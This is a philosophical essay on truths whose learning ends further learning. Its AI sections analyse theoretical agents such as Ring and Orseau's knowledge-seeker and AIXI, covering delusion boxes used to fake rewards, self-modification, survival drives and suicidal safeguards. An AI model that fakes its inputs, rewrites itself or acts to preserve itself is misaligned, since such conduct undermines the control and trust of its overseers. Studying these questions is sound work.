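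One objection to the second step is that she knows more about her faculties than where they came from. A woman who buys a lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but once the jackpot is in her bank account she needn't doubt that she has won. A naturalist might similarly cite the fact that planes designed by human engineers stay in the air as evidence that human faculties are reliable.

Plantinga could answer that she used the same faculties to find out about the planes. That is true, but everyone has to rely on their own faculties. Someone who believes that God gave her reliable faculties also used them to form that belief.

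Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, claim to find serious errors in this argument and in a preliminary one meant to show that naturalism and evolution are probably not both true. Plantinga (2003), in *Probability and defeaters*, admits an error in the preliminary argument but says it doesn't affect the main one.

If the main argument works, naturalism and evolution could both be true, but nobody could know that they were. The second step looks weakest, because a low probability given one fact often stops mattering when one knows other facts.

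### Boltzmann brains

The physicist Sean Carroll argues that some theories in cosmology undermine themselves in a similar way. If the universe lasts long enough and undergoes random fluctuations, particles will occasionally form, by chance, a short-lived conscious brain with false memories. In some theories, these *Boltzmann brains* vastly outnumber ordinary observers.

If a cosmological theory implies that nearly all observers are Boltzmann brains, which form by random fluctuation, then a physicist who accepts the theory should think that she is probably one too. She can't rule this out by looking twice at the microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, and finding it still there. Carroll (2017) points out in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* that nearly all the observers in such a universe who remember looking twice are also the result of random fluctuations. If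 she is one of them, everything she thinks she knows about physics, including her reasons for accepting the theory, probably came together in her head by chance.

Carroll calls such theories "cognitively unstable", because nobody can accept one and also believe they have good reason to. He recommends giving them a probability of zero, or very close to it, before looking at any evidence. He admits that one of them might still be true.

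Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, find the fault in the argument that we are Boltzmann brains. Physicists infer the laws of nature from records of the past, so they can't use those laws to conclude that the records are false.

Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees with Carroll that the theories are unstable but thinks ordinary reasoning about probability already rules them out. Elga uses his pill bottle example to explain why. Boltzmann brains may have a far wider range of experiences than humans, just as random strings are far more varied than drug labels. An orderly life that includes a physics degree would then be much less surprising for a human than for a Boltzmann brain.

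An example with invented numbers shows how strong this reply could be. Suppose the chance of having the physicist's exact experiences is 1 in 10²⁰ for a human in a small universe without Boltzmann brains, and 1 in 10⁵⁰ for a Boltzmann brain in a large one. Her experiences then favour the first possibility by a factor of 10³⁰. Even if she first thought the second was a million times more likely, she should end up almost certain that she is a human in a small universe.

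Elga concludes that the instability is an illusion. On these assumptions, an observer can be confident that she is human and have no reason to change her mind. If she instead denies that she is equally likely to be any of the observers with her experiences, she can believe that she is human even in a large universe. If her experiences were much more likely if she were a Boltzmann brain than on any other hypothesis, she would have a real reason to think she was one, as in the pill example.

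But Elga's model describes someone who starts with sensible probabilities and updates them correctly. A Boltzmann brain, which came together by chance a second ago, has no reason to think that its starting probabilities were sensible or that it updated them correctly. So Elga may have shown that evidence could favour being a Boltzmann brain, but not that a Boltzmann brain could know it was one.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) rejects Carroll's advice for a different reason. It argues that anyone who reasons without an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to expect some patterns rather than others, must conclude that she is probably a Boltzmann brain, even if the universe contains none. On this view, a physicist with a suitable bias could learn that most observers are Boltzmann brains and still make ordinary inferences.

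### Truths that a person cannot know

Plantinga and Carroll both rely on disputed claims about probability. In other cases, a little logic is enough to show that a person can't know something. Suppose there is a silver coin in a box, and the woman who owns the box doesn't know it. Her neighbour, who put the coin there, may know both of these facts. But the owner can't know that there is a coin in the box and that she doesn't know there is:

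1. Suppose that she does know this.
2. Anyone who knows two things together knows each of them, so she knows that there is a coin in the box.
3. She also knows that she doesn't know there is a coin in the box.
4. Nobody can know something false, so she doesn't know that there is a coin in the box.
5. Steps 2 and 4 contradict each other, so she can't know what step 1 supposed.

If p means "there is a coin in the box" and K means "she knows that", then K(p ∧ ¬Kp) implies Kp ∧ ¬Kp.

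The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls this sort of truth a *blindspot*. It is consistent, so it could be true, but a particular person can't know it. A blindspot can also depend on the time. If the owner looks in the box on Tuesday, she can then know that there was a coin in it on Monday and that she didn't know it then.

Fitch's paradox of knowability, named after the logician Frederic Fitch, starts from the assumption that every truth could be known by somebody. Now take a truth that nobody will ever know, such as the exact number of hairs on Homer's head when he died. "That was the number, and nobody ever knows it" is also true, but nobody could know it, because knowing the first half would make the second half false. So if every truth could be known, every truth would be known by somebody at some time. That seems absurd, and one natural conclusion is that some truths can't be known. JC Beall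 and Graham Priest proposed a solution that allows some contradictions to be true. *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability and the Knower Paradox* (Santos 2017) criticises this solution.

Sorensen has a related view about people who get evidence that they will always be wrong about something. Christensen describes a neurologist who tests a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when they are not. Somebody then puts the device on her head. Sorensen holds that no evidence could make it rational for her to believe that it will work on her, because she could then infer from her own belief about her brain state that the belief was false. Earl Conee thinks she may accept that the device works if she suspends judgement about her brain state and doesn't draw the obvious conclusion, so she could perhaps know an uncomfortable fact about herself by not thinking it through.

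Someone can learn "I will learn nothing after this" without contradiction, although it sounds just as paradoxical. If the woman learns at noon that she will learn nothing after noon, she knows it at noon and learns nothing later. Her learning it would be contradictory only if the claim covered noon too, because she would then be learning that she was learning nothing. The claim will rarely be true of someone who stays awake and alert, since at one o'clock she will probably learn that it is one o'clock. But someone who has just opened Friedman's box and has a second to live might well know that she will learn nothing more.

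### What she can want to know

These facts fall into three groups.

| Kind of fact | Example | Can she know it? |
|---|---|---|
| It can be known, and then it blocks learning | The answer in the milder box | Yes |
| It cannot be known | "There is a coin in the box and I don't know it" | No, but other people can |
| It loses its support once she believes it | "All my reasoning is unreliable", if she worked this out for herself | Not on those grounds |

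If she wants to know the answer in the milder box, what she wants is possible. It would be impossible only if the fact could not be known or would lose its support once she believed it. Even then, she may be able to get most of what she wants. For example, if she wonders whether her reasoning is unreliable, she might find out from a source that doesn't depend on the faulty part.

Blindspots don't threaten ordinary curiosity. Anyone who doesn't yet know about the coin has a blindspot like the owner's, and can remove it by looking in the box. She never learns that there is a coin and that she doesn't know there is one, but she has no reason to mind, because once she looks, she does know. A blindspot also can't be an answer that makes further knowledge impossible for her, because she can't know it.

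One might reply that people can wish for the impossible. Mathematicians spent centuries trying to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Their wish was sensible before anyone proved it impossible.

The reply is right about wishes, and shows that a wish can fail the third test of coherence without being foolish. But a preference compares outcomes. If the owner of the box says she would rather know her blindspot than not, the outcome she ranks first is impossible. Once she understands this, she can still wish to know her blindspot, but she can't sensibly give anything up for that knowledge.

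*Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2024) proposes a more general standard, under which a set of attitudes is coherent, roughly, if it is logically possible for all of them to fit the world at once. A wish to know a blindspot would fail this standard because nothing could satisfy it. But if the standard covers ordinary desires, it seems too strict. Someone can want to spend all of Saturday at the seaside and also want to spend all of it in the mountains without being confused, even though she will have to choose.

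A different account, from Rosa (2022), might seem to offer a quicker argument against wanting an answer that ends knowledge. In *Coherence and Knowability*, Rosa argues that incoherent beliefs are flawed because they can't all be knowledge at the same time. Someone may believe that aliens exist and also that her evidence doesn't support this. Both beliefs could be true, but she can't know both, because she can know that aliens exist only if her evidence supports it. The volunteer would have the same problem if he stayed sure about Ferdinand while believing that he couldn't reason reliably about such puzzles.

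This account doesn't apply directly to preferences, because a preference can't be knowledge. Rosa notes that it would be trivial to say circular preferences can't all be knowledge together, since the same is true of sensible ones. He tentatively suggests a different standard of success, such as that a preference for A over B succeeds if A is in some sense better. Circular preferences would then be incoherent because they can't all succeed. But a preference for opening the milder box over a life of study could succeed, because opening it could be better even though she would never learn anything again.

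## A knowledge-seeking AI offered an observation that disables it

No real person cares only about knowledge, so we have to partly guess what the sailor or the woman with the box would do. Theorists of artificial intelligence have used a formula to define an agent that does care only about knowledge, so we can calculate its choices from the formula. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call it a knowledge-seeking agent. It is an idealisation that no real computer could run.

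The agent alternates between taking actions and receiving observations. Ring and Orseau treat its environment as a computer program that turns its actions into observations. The agent doesn't know which program it faces. It starts with a prior probability for each possible program and rules out every program that would have produced different observations from the ones it has seen.

Let h be the history of everything the agent has done and seen, and let ρ(h) be the total prior probability of the programs that still fit that history. At the start every program fits, so ρ(h) is 1. The agent's utility is

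u(h) = −ρ(h),

so the more it rules out, the better it does. It counts this utility only at a single point, m steps ahead, and doesn't care how much it knows before then. The sailor who counts his stock of knowledge at the end of his life does something similar, but the agent's date moves forward with every step it takes.

### A device for fooling oneself

Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three others, which seek rewards, a fixed goal and correct predictions respectively. They imagine giving each of them a *delusion box*, which lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it likes. The reward-seeking agent sets the box to show the maximum reward forever. The goal-seeking agent makes its goal appear to have been reached, and the prediction-seeking agent feeds itself something easy to predict.

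The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the box after discovering that it exists. Suppose 256 of 1,024 equally likely environments contain a box. When the agent discovers the box, ρ(h) falls to 1/4. If it then watches only what it has told the box to show, ρ(h) stays at 1/4, because the agent would see the same thing in all 256 environments. It has to look at the real world to rule out more of them.

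Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can die. The reward-seeking agent then acts only to survive, since it can get the maximum reward as long as its code stays intact. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, because it needs its code to keep choosing informative actions. But survival isn't enough to meet its goal, since it may observe nothing new even with its code intact.

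Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for building a general artificial intelligence. They present their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems, and their argument about the delusion box assumes an agent that already knows its true environment. Their account also implies that the agent wants to survive only so that it can learn more. If somebody offered it enough knowledge now, it should be willing to give up its future.

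### The Simpleton Gambit

A companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), introduces the Simpleton Gambit and uses it to discuss whether the same kinds of agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, an agent is offered an extremely high reward for making itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts, because it could not get as much in any other way. If it was mistaken about the offer, it ends up with very little and can do nothing about it.

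In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt (2016) argues that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. But an agent that meets this condition will still accept the gambit if the reward is real.

The knowledge-seeking agent can be rewarded only with knowledge. This limits the offer, because the most the agent can learn is which environment it is in. The agent may also lose less than one would expect by becoming a simpleton. In Ring and Orseau's version, a simpleton always takes the same action, so it can't choose what to observe, but it still receives observations that can continue to rule out environments.

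The gambit becomes a knowledge-ending answer if the agent sees the same blank screen forever after the disabling observation. The agent knew this would happen, so seeing the blank screen rules nothing out.

### An offer of eight bits

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely environments. Each ordinary step rules out half of those that remain, which gives the agent 1 bit of information, so it needs ten steps to find out which environment it is in. At the start, it gets a single chance to make the disabling observation instead of taking an ordinary step. This would give it 8 bits immediately, leaving 1,024 / 2⁸ = 4 possible environments, and then nothing. (Step 1 here is the next observation. Ring and Orseau number it 0.)

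| Steps ahead (m) | Environments left if it accepts | Environments left if it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 512 | Accept |
| 4 | 4 | 64 | Accept |
| 7 | 4 | 8 | Accept |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | Refuse |
| 10 or more | 4 | 1 | Refuse |

An agent that looks fewer than 8 steps ahead accepts, and one that looks further ahead refuses. So Ring and Orseau's claim that the agent tries to survive holds only if the agent looks far enough ahead, and how far is enough depends on the offer.

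If the offer stays open, the agent can save the disabling observation for last, as the woman with the box can when her list is finite. It could gain all 10 bits by taking two ordinary steps and then making that observation.

But the moving date can make the agent change its mind. Suppose there are 2²⁰ environments, about a million, so it won't soon run out of things to learn. It looks 10 steps ahead and knows it will get one chance to make the disabling observation, at step 5. At the start, it cares about what it will know at step 10. If it accepts, it will have 4 bits from ordinary observations plus 8 from the disabling one, or 12 in all. If it refuses, it will have 10, so it plans to accept.

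After four steps, however, it cares about what it will know at step 14. Accepting would still leave it with 12 bits, but refusing would now leave it with 14, so it refuses, even though it has learned nothing unexpected about the offer.

This agent fails the test that a preference must not reverse just because time passes. It plans to accept the disabling observation and then refuses, the opposite of the present-biased sailor, who plans to row on and then stops. The reversal comes from its horizon rather than from any wish to be disabled, because an agent that cared about a fixed date, such as step 10, would accept at step 5 as planned. When Ring and Orseau let the agent modify itself, its formula takes account of what its future code will do. Such an agent could foresee its refusal and might rewrite itself in advance to accept, much as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast.

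### Bits or probabilities

So far it makes no difference whether the agent maximises −ρ(h) or the number of bits it has gained, because it knows exactly how much information each choice will give it. When it is uncertain about this, the two measures can lead to different choices.

Suppose the disabling observation is a message. In half of the 1,024 environments the message is "nothing", and in each of the other 512 it names the environment. The agent looks 3 steps ahead, so it will get 3 ordinary bits if it refuses the message.

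Even the message "nothing" is worth 1 bit, since it rules out the 512 environments in which the agent would have seen a name. A name is worth 10 bits. On average, accepting gives the agent

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 bits,

which is better than 3. The average of −ρ(h) if it accepts is

0.5 × (−1/2) + 0.5 × (−1/1,024) ≈ −0.2505,

and if it refuses, −ρ(h) is −1/8 = −0.125. An agent that maximises expected bits should accept, and one that maximises expected −ρ(h) should refuse.

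The two measures disagree because most of the increase in −ρ(h) comes from the first few bits. The first bit raises it from −1 to −0.5, while the tenth raises it by less than 0.001. The agent therefore avoids risking its early bits, and the possibility of knowing everything does little to make up for a 50% chance of the message "nothing". By this measure, just two ordinary steps are very slightly better than the message, while by the other it takes six steps to do better.

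The same caution can also push the agent towards a disabling observation. Suppose the agent is again offered a guaranteed 8 bits and looks 10 steps ahead, but this time refusing carries a 1% chance that something breaks at once and it never learns anything. Refusing yields 9.9 bits on average, so an agent that counts bits still refuses. But the average of −ρ(h) is about −0.011 if the agent refuses and −0.004 if it accepts, so Ring and Orseau's agent takes the 8 bits and is disabled.

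Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention "square" and "Shannon" versions of Orseau's agent. The names fit these two measures. Weighting each ρ(h) by its own probability squares it, and measuring in bits uses the logarithm, as Claude Shannon's measure of information does. Either measure gives a consistent ranking, and "wanting knowledge" doesn't determine which to use.

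### Death as missing probability

In these examples, the disabled agent keeps seeing a blank screen. But death might mean that it sees nothing at all, and then someone has to decide what value to give the missing future.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study this question in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for AIXI, a theoretical agent that tries to maximise its reward. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. Some of the programs it considers may stop producing output, and no algorithm can filter them all out, so its probabilities for the next observation may add up to less than 1. If it gives 50% to one observation, 30% to another and nothing to any others, 20% is missing. They interpret this 20% as the probability that the agent dies, because an agent that receives no observation can't take another action.

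AIXI calculates the value of an action by multiplying the reward in each possible future by that future's probability and adding up the results. Futures in which the agent is dead are missing from this sum, so death has a value of exactly zero. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI behaves as if it might enter a state in which its reward is 0 forever.

Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, just as lowering every mark in a class by 10 doesn't change the ranking. But here the subtraction changes only the rewards an agent gets while alive, because death always counts as 0. Death is therefore the worst possible result if rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best if they run from −1 to 0. With rewards from 0 to 1, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever it can get anything better. Martin and colleagues prove that when all the rewards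 are negative, such an agent will kill itself as soon as it can.

Their theorems are about rewards, but the same arithmetic applies to Ring and Orseau's formula. Since −ρ(h) is never above zero, an agent that treats death as worth zero would prefer death to any amount of knowledge. Everitt writes the knowledge-seeking agent's utility as 1 − ρ(h), which differs only by a constant but keeps the utility positive, so the agent prefers to stay alive.

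The table shows both versions for the offer of 8 bits, when the agent looks 10 steps ahead.

| What happens | −ρ(h) | 1 − ρ(h) |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses and identifies its environment | −0.001 | 0.999 |
| It accepts and then sees a blank screen | −0.004 | 0.996 |
| It accepts and dies, and death counts as zero | 0 | 0 |

The agent that maximises −ρ(h) wants to be destroyed only because of where its designer set the zero point of its utility scale, not because of the 8 bits. It would place just as much value on an accident that destroyed it and taught it nothing, so it doesn't want a knowledge-ending answer.

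Ring and Orseau's claim that their agent protects itself holds despite this objection, because in their model an agent whose code has changed still has a history containing observations. But the claim depends on modelling death that way. Martin and colleagues suggest the suicidal version might serve as a safeguard, making an AI destroy itself once it became capable enough to be a threat. They admit that such an AI would also be dangerous.

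### Other values for a missing future

Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability has much to do with death. They point out that if we do interpret it as death, we have to give a utility to histories that stop. That utility doesn't have to be zero. We could give a history that stops after the disabling observation a utility of −1/256, the value of the agent's record when it died. The agent would then accept the observation if it looked fewer than 8 steps ahead and refuse it if it looked further, as it does with the blank screen.

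Wyeth and Hutter also propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. On this view, when a program stops making predictions, the agent doesn't know what comes next, so it assigns the missing probability the value of the worst possible future. For the knowledge-seeking agent, that is a future in which it learns nothing more, so the result is again −1/256. Adding a constant to the utility now raises the value of the missing futures along with all the others, so −ρ(h) and 1 − ρ(h) lead to the same choices. They concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

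They set one condition on utility functions, roughly that the distant future can make only a small difference. Without it, an agent may have no best plan, like the immortal woman with the halving list. In their example, an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. An agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead doesn't have this problem, because nothing after those steps counts.

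### Trying everything

An AI may also make a disabling observation without knowing that it is disabling. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a certain kind of agent that explores thoroughly will almost inevitably be destroyed or incapacitated.

Their theorem is about reward-seeking agents. Such an agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, it eventually does about as well as any agent could from its current position. This sounds like a modest requirement, since an agent that has fallen into a pit meets it by doing as well as possible there. The theorem also assumes that there is no heaven, meaning that in the true environment no course of action leads towards the maximum reward forever.

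Given these assumptions, for any event you like, the event will happen or will become inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with more than a negligible chance. The proof works like this:

1. Suppose that some situation recurs forever, and that the agent carries out a certain plan in it only five times.
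2. There is another computable environment that matches the true one until someone carries out the plan a sixth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent would see the same things in both environments, so it would behave the same way in both and never make the sixth attempt.
4. In the second environment, it would therefore keep passing up the maximum reward for something clearly worse, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.
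5. The same argument works for any other number, so an asymptotically optimal agent must carry out the plan infinitely many times.

Suppose the event is the agent's destruction, and each attempt at the plan has at least a 1% chance of causing it. The agent then has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and at most about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. If it keeps trying forever, its chance of surviving is zero.

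The agent can avoid destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent that can't even destroy itself must, they argue, have lost many abilities. That is often true, but the theorem doesn't establish why destruction becomes inaccessible. An agent that had found a way to make itself permanently safe would also count as incapacitated.

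They give a weaker version of the theorem for agents that approach the best possible performance only on average. Two of the known asymptotically optimal agents, BayesExp and Inq, explore by acting like knowledge-seeking agents for a while. They do this less and less often, because they can gain only a finite amount of information, but they never rule it out for good.

A pure knowledge-seeker need not destroy itself. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proves that his agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizons, but the agent's aim is to explore the world rather than to collect rewards. Step 2 of the proof needs an environment that can start giving the maximum reward at any time. No environment can do that for an agent whose utility is −ρ(h), because that utility depends on what the agent has ruled out. So the theorem doesn't directly apply to such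 an agent, and the agent that looks 10 steps ahead in the earlier example has a good reason to refuse the disabling observation.

### When to stop exploring

One of the theorem's three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

Most people would say he did the right thing, and an agent that updates its probabilities in the standard way can reach the same decision. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown time, which may never come, and then gives 1 forever. The agent assigns a 50% probability to the second button never giving a reward, and 25% to its giving one from the start. It values a reward at each step 90% as much as the same reward one step earlier.

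If the agent always presses the first button, it gets 0.5 per step. Suppose it tries the second button once at the start, stays with it if it pays, and otherwise goes back to the first. Its average, weighted towards the early steps, is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59,

so it should try the second button. But suppose that it tries the button again at step 100 and still gets nothing. The chance that the button will ever pay is then only 1 in 103. Another attempt would be worth at most about 0.46, which is less than the 0.5 it can have for certain, so it should stop trying.

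The agent may be wrong. If the second button starts giving rewards at step 101, the agent will never find out. An asymptotically optimal agent can't accept this risk, so it has to keep trying things until one destroys it. Cohen and colleagues say that, given their theorem, it seems reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring at some point.

Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor explore for it. The more information Mentee expects to gain by watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps, using a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents,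 and it handed over control in about 7% of steps.

Mentee is safe only while it explores, and only if its mentor is safe. It can still fall into a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs. It also permanently gives up some knowledge. A mentor who knows that a box disables people won't open it, so Mentee will learn to leave the box alone without learning what is inside.

An agent that explores for itself can't learn everything about such a box either. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI becomes more and more confident that its environment is safe, whether or not it is. Suppose it starts by thinking that an action is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 10% chance of killing it each time. If it survives 20 attempts, it should be about 89% sure that the action is harmless. This reasoning is sound, but the only event that could count against the conclusion is the agent's own death,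 which it can't learn from.

### Does a disabled agent know anything?

The offer of 8 bits is tempting only if they still count for the agent after it is disabled. Under the formula, they do, because ρ(h) depends only on the history. Its value would be the same if the history were just a printout in a drawer, so it doesn't measure whether anything knows the history.

A disabled agent might be better off than a drawer. If it can still think but no longer act, it is like the woman who has opened the milder box. It has the answer and can work out what follows, so it seems fair to say that it knows the answer. But Ring and Orseau's simpleton takes the same action whatever its history contains, and no part of it reads that history. People in comas may keep their knowledge because they could use it if they woke up, but the simpleton isn't going to wake up.

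If the simpleton knows nothing, accepting the offer leaves the agent with no knowledge even one step later. An agent that wanted to *know* things should then refuse, no matter how far ahead it looked. Its wish for this particular answer would also fail the test that what it wants could exist, because the observation would destroy the agent before it could know the answer.

Television static makes the gap between records and knowledge even clearer. Ring and Orseau's environments are deterministic programs, so different patterns of static come from different programs, and every new speck on the screen rules some of them out. A simpleton watching an untuned television would therefore keep lowering ρ(h) forever, and by the formula it would always be learning.

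Cohen and colleagues describe a later knowledge-seeking agent that avoids part of this problem. It maximises the expected change in its probabilities, and its environments can include chance. Once it is sure that the static is random, more static doesn't change those probabilities. But one could still calculate from a simpleton's record how the probabilities would have changed, so this measure doesn't require anybody to know anything either.

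A disabled agent may lose its record of the observation, since it can't make backups. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that theorists usually give their agents a perfect memory, whereas a real agent's memory is part of its environment, which can alter it. Suppose that each step after the disabling observation has a 5% chance of wiping the disabled agent's record, and that an agent that refuses the observation can keep its own record safe. If knowledge is measured in bits, the agent should accept only if it looks at most 6 steps ahead, compared with 7 without this risk.

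Somebody else might read the record before it disappears. Engineers can send a probe into a planet's atmosphere knowing that it will burn up, because they want the readings it sends back as it falls. Their plan is coherent, but the engineers, not the probe, end up with the knowledge.

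## Telling an AI that all knowledge is good

A theorist can give a knowledge-seeking agent its goal as a formula, but no company builds AI that way. The closest example in industry is the mission Elon Musk set for his company xAI in July 2023, to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). Two days later, Musk said in a talk on Twitter that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He added that the AI should try to reduce the error in what it thinks is true, although it might never fully reach the truth (Readwise's transcript of the talk).

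In July 2025, around the release of a new version of xAI's chatbot, Grok 4, Musk thought AI would "most likely" be good for humanity. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that he wanted to be there to see it whether it turned out good or bad. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and, according to Quartz, now calls it SpaceXAI. That month Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that xAI's mission was still to understand the universe, which meant being "curious about all things in the universe".

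Neither Musk nor SpaceXAI seems to have said that all knowledge is good. The closest line is in the company's *Understand the Universe*: "AI's knowledge should be all-encompassing and as far-reaching as possible." This is nearest to the more-is-better reading, because it is about how much an AI should know, not whether each fact has value of its own.

Musk also told Patel that "you can't understand the universe if you don't exist". An AI with his goal would therefore have a reason to refuse an answer that would destroy it. But a large enough answer could be worth more than everything the AI would learn by surviving, which would outweigh that reason. The reason also doesn't apply to the milder box, because an AI that opened it would still exist but could never learn anything else about the universe.

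### Aquinas, Ross and Finnis

At the start of his commentary on Aristotle's *On the Soul*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas says that all knowledge is good. He reasons that the good of a thing is whatever completes it, and that knowledge completes a human being.

But Aquinas didn't think people should always pursue knowledge. In the *Summa Theologiae* he treats curiosity as a vice. He says that knowing a truth is good in itself, but it can be bad because of what follows, for example if it makes someone proud or helps him sin. Studying can also go wrong, as when a priest reads plays when he should be reading the Gospels, a man consults demons about the future, or someone takes on questions too hard for him and ends up believing something false.

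Aquinas therefore accepts something like the claim that each piece of knowledge is good, but rejects the rule that we should always acquire it. He could say that the answer in the box is good to know but that opening the box is still wrong.

W. D. Ross gives an argument closer to the more-is-better reading in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He imagines two universes with equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, but people in one understand far more about nature and its laws. He thinks that universe is plainly better. Ross thinks that even knowing how many storeys a building has, without knowing how this relates to any other fact, is better than being wrong about it, but worth much less than understanding general principles. So for Ross, adding more isolated facts of this kind wouldn't be enough to make the other universe as good.

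John Finnis, a legal philosopher, argues that nobody can deny the value of knowledge without refuting himself. The argument in his *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that someone seriously asserts that truth is not worth knowing for its own sake.
2. By asserting this seriously, he offers it as true, and as worth knowing because it is true.
3. So he is committed to thinking that truth is worth knowing.
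4. That contradicts what he asserted.

The sentence he asserts doesn't contradict itself. The trouble comes from asserting it, as when someone sings the words "I am not singing".

The second step is open to doubt. A man might tell his friend that truth isn't worth knowing for its own sake just to get her to leave the library for dinner. He would think his remark useful, but he needn't think it worth knowing for any other reason. The argument works better against people who debate the value of truth because they want to get the answer right, who probably include most readers of Finnis.

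In any case, Finnis's argument doesn't refute the woman who refuses to open the box. If she says, "I won't open it, because I'd never learn anything again," she is giving the value of knowledge as her reason. She can even say that the answer in the box is worth nothing. That commits her to thinking that her remark is worth knowing, but the remark is a different truth from the one in the box. And if she puts the box in a cupboard without a word, she has asserted nothing that Finnis could use against her.

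Finnis says that calling knowledge good doesn't mean that every truth is equally worth knowing, or that everyone should always pursue knowledge. His argument therefore doesn't support the always-acquire rule. It doesn't fully support the each-item reading either, because asserting one thing commits a person at most to the value of some truths.

### Pointless truths and harmful ones

A defender of the each-item reading has to say that even pointless truths have some value. He can say that nobody bothers to learn them because the effort outweighs that value. In *The value of knowledge*, Ryan (2014) tests this explanation with a pointless truth that someone learns with almost no effort. Suppose, for instance, that a man waiting for a bus glances down and sees seven pebbles beside his shoe. If he is no better off for knowing this, effort can't explain why, because he spent hardly any.

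Ryan thinks we should reject an argument based on the work of the philosopher John Greco, who regards knowledge as a kind of achievement. According to the argument, achievements are part of a good life, so all knowledge has some value for its own sake, even if other things outweigh it. But noticing some pebbles is barely an achievement, so it does seem a weak basis for saying that the man's life has gone better.

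The defender can reply that the value is there but too small to notice, just as bathroom scales don't register the weight of an eyelash. Intuition is probably too imprecise to settle the matter, so the defender would need another argument to show that the value isn't zero.

If pointless truths have no value, the each-item reading is false, but that doesn't make it inconsistent. The more-is-better reading could still be true if truths about the pebbles count for zero. Some choices about the box would also become easy. If it contains only the number of stairs in an office building, someone who leaves it shut loses nothing of value.

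Other truths do harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Sometimes the harm falls on the person who learns the fact. For example, a dying mother hears that her son has been killed in a distant war and spends her last days in despair. In a milder case, Bostrom's father used to avoid the news so that he could enjoy replays of football matches, but Bostrom's grandfather, who had watched them live, would drop hints about the scores.

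These facts make people unhappy without reducing what they know. They are consistent with the each-item reading, which allows happiness to outweigh the value of a fact. But Bostrom also describes truths that make people know less. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated how many countries there are in Africa. Those who had seen a higher number tended to give a higher estimate. Learning a true fact about the wheel had made their estimates less accurate.

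He also warns that learning about human biases can make people worse at learning, because it gives them clever ways to dismiss objections. A man who has read about bias and now blames all criticism on it has found something like a mild knowledge-ending answer. He can still learn, but much less than if he had never read about bias.

Bostrom uses the term "information system hazard" for inputs that make a computer misbehave, such as viruses and worms. An AI that followed the always-acquire rule would have to open every email attachment it received to learn what was inside.

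### Two readings that fit together

We can show that two claims are consistent by describing one situation in which both are true. Suppose an AI has two options. It can open a box and learn A, which is worth 3 units, and then never learn anything else. Or it can leave the box shut and learn B and C, which are worth 2 units each, before its owner switches it off. The options are otherwise the same.

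A, B and C all have some value, as the each-item reading requires. Leaving the box shut gives the AI more knowledge, whether we count facts (two against one) or units (4 against 3). If that outcome is also better, the more-is-better reading holds too. So the two readings are consistent, even though A is a knowledge-ending answer.

The AI can refuse A even if A is good, because it gives up A to get something better. Similarly, a diner who orders the soup doesn't have to think that the fish is bad. If A were worth 5 units instead of 3, and the AI measured its knowledge in units, it should open the box, and both readings would again be true.

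The readings can have different implications when things other than knowledge matter. If one outcome contains slightly more knowledge than another but much more pain, the more-is-better reading, taken strictly, still makes it the better outcome. Anybody who thinks the pain outweighs the knowledge has to reject that reading or add "other things being equal", as Ross does in effect by giving his two universes the same virtue and pleasure. An AI that cares only about knowledge would not need the qualification.

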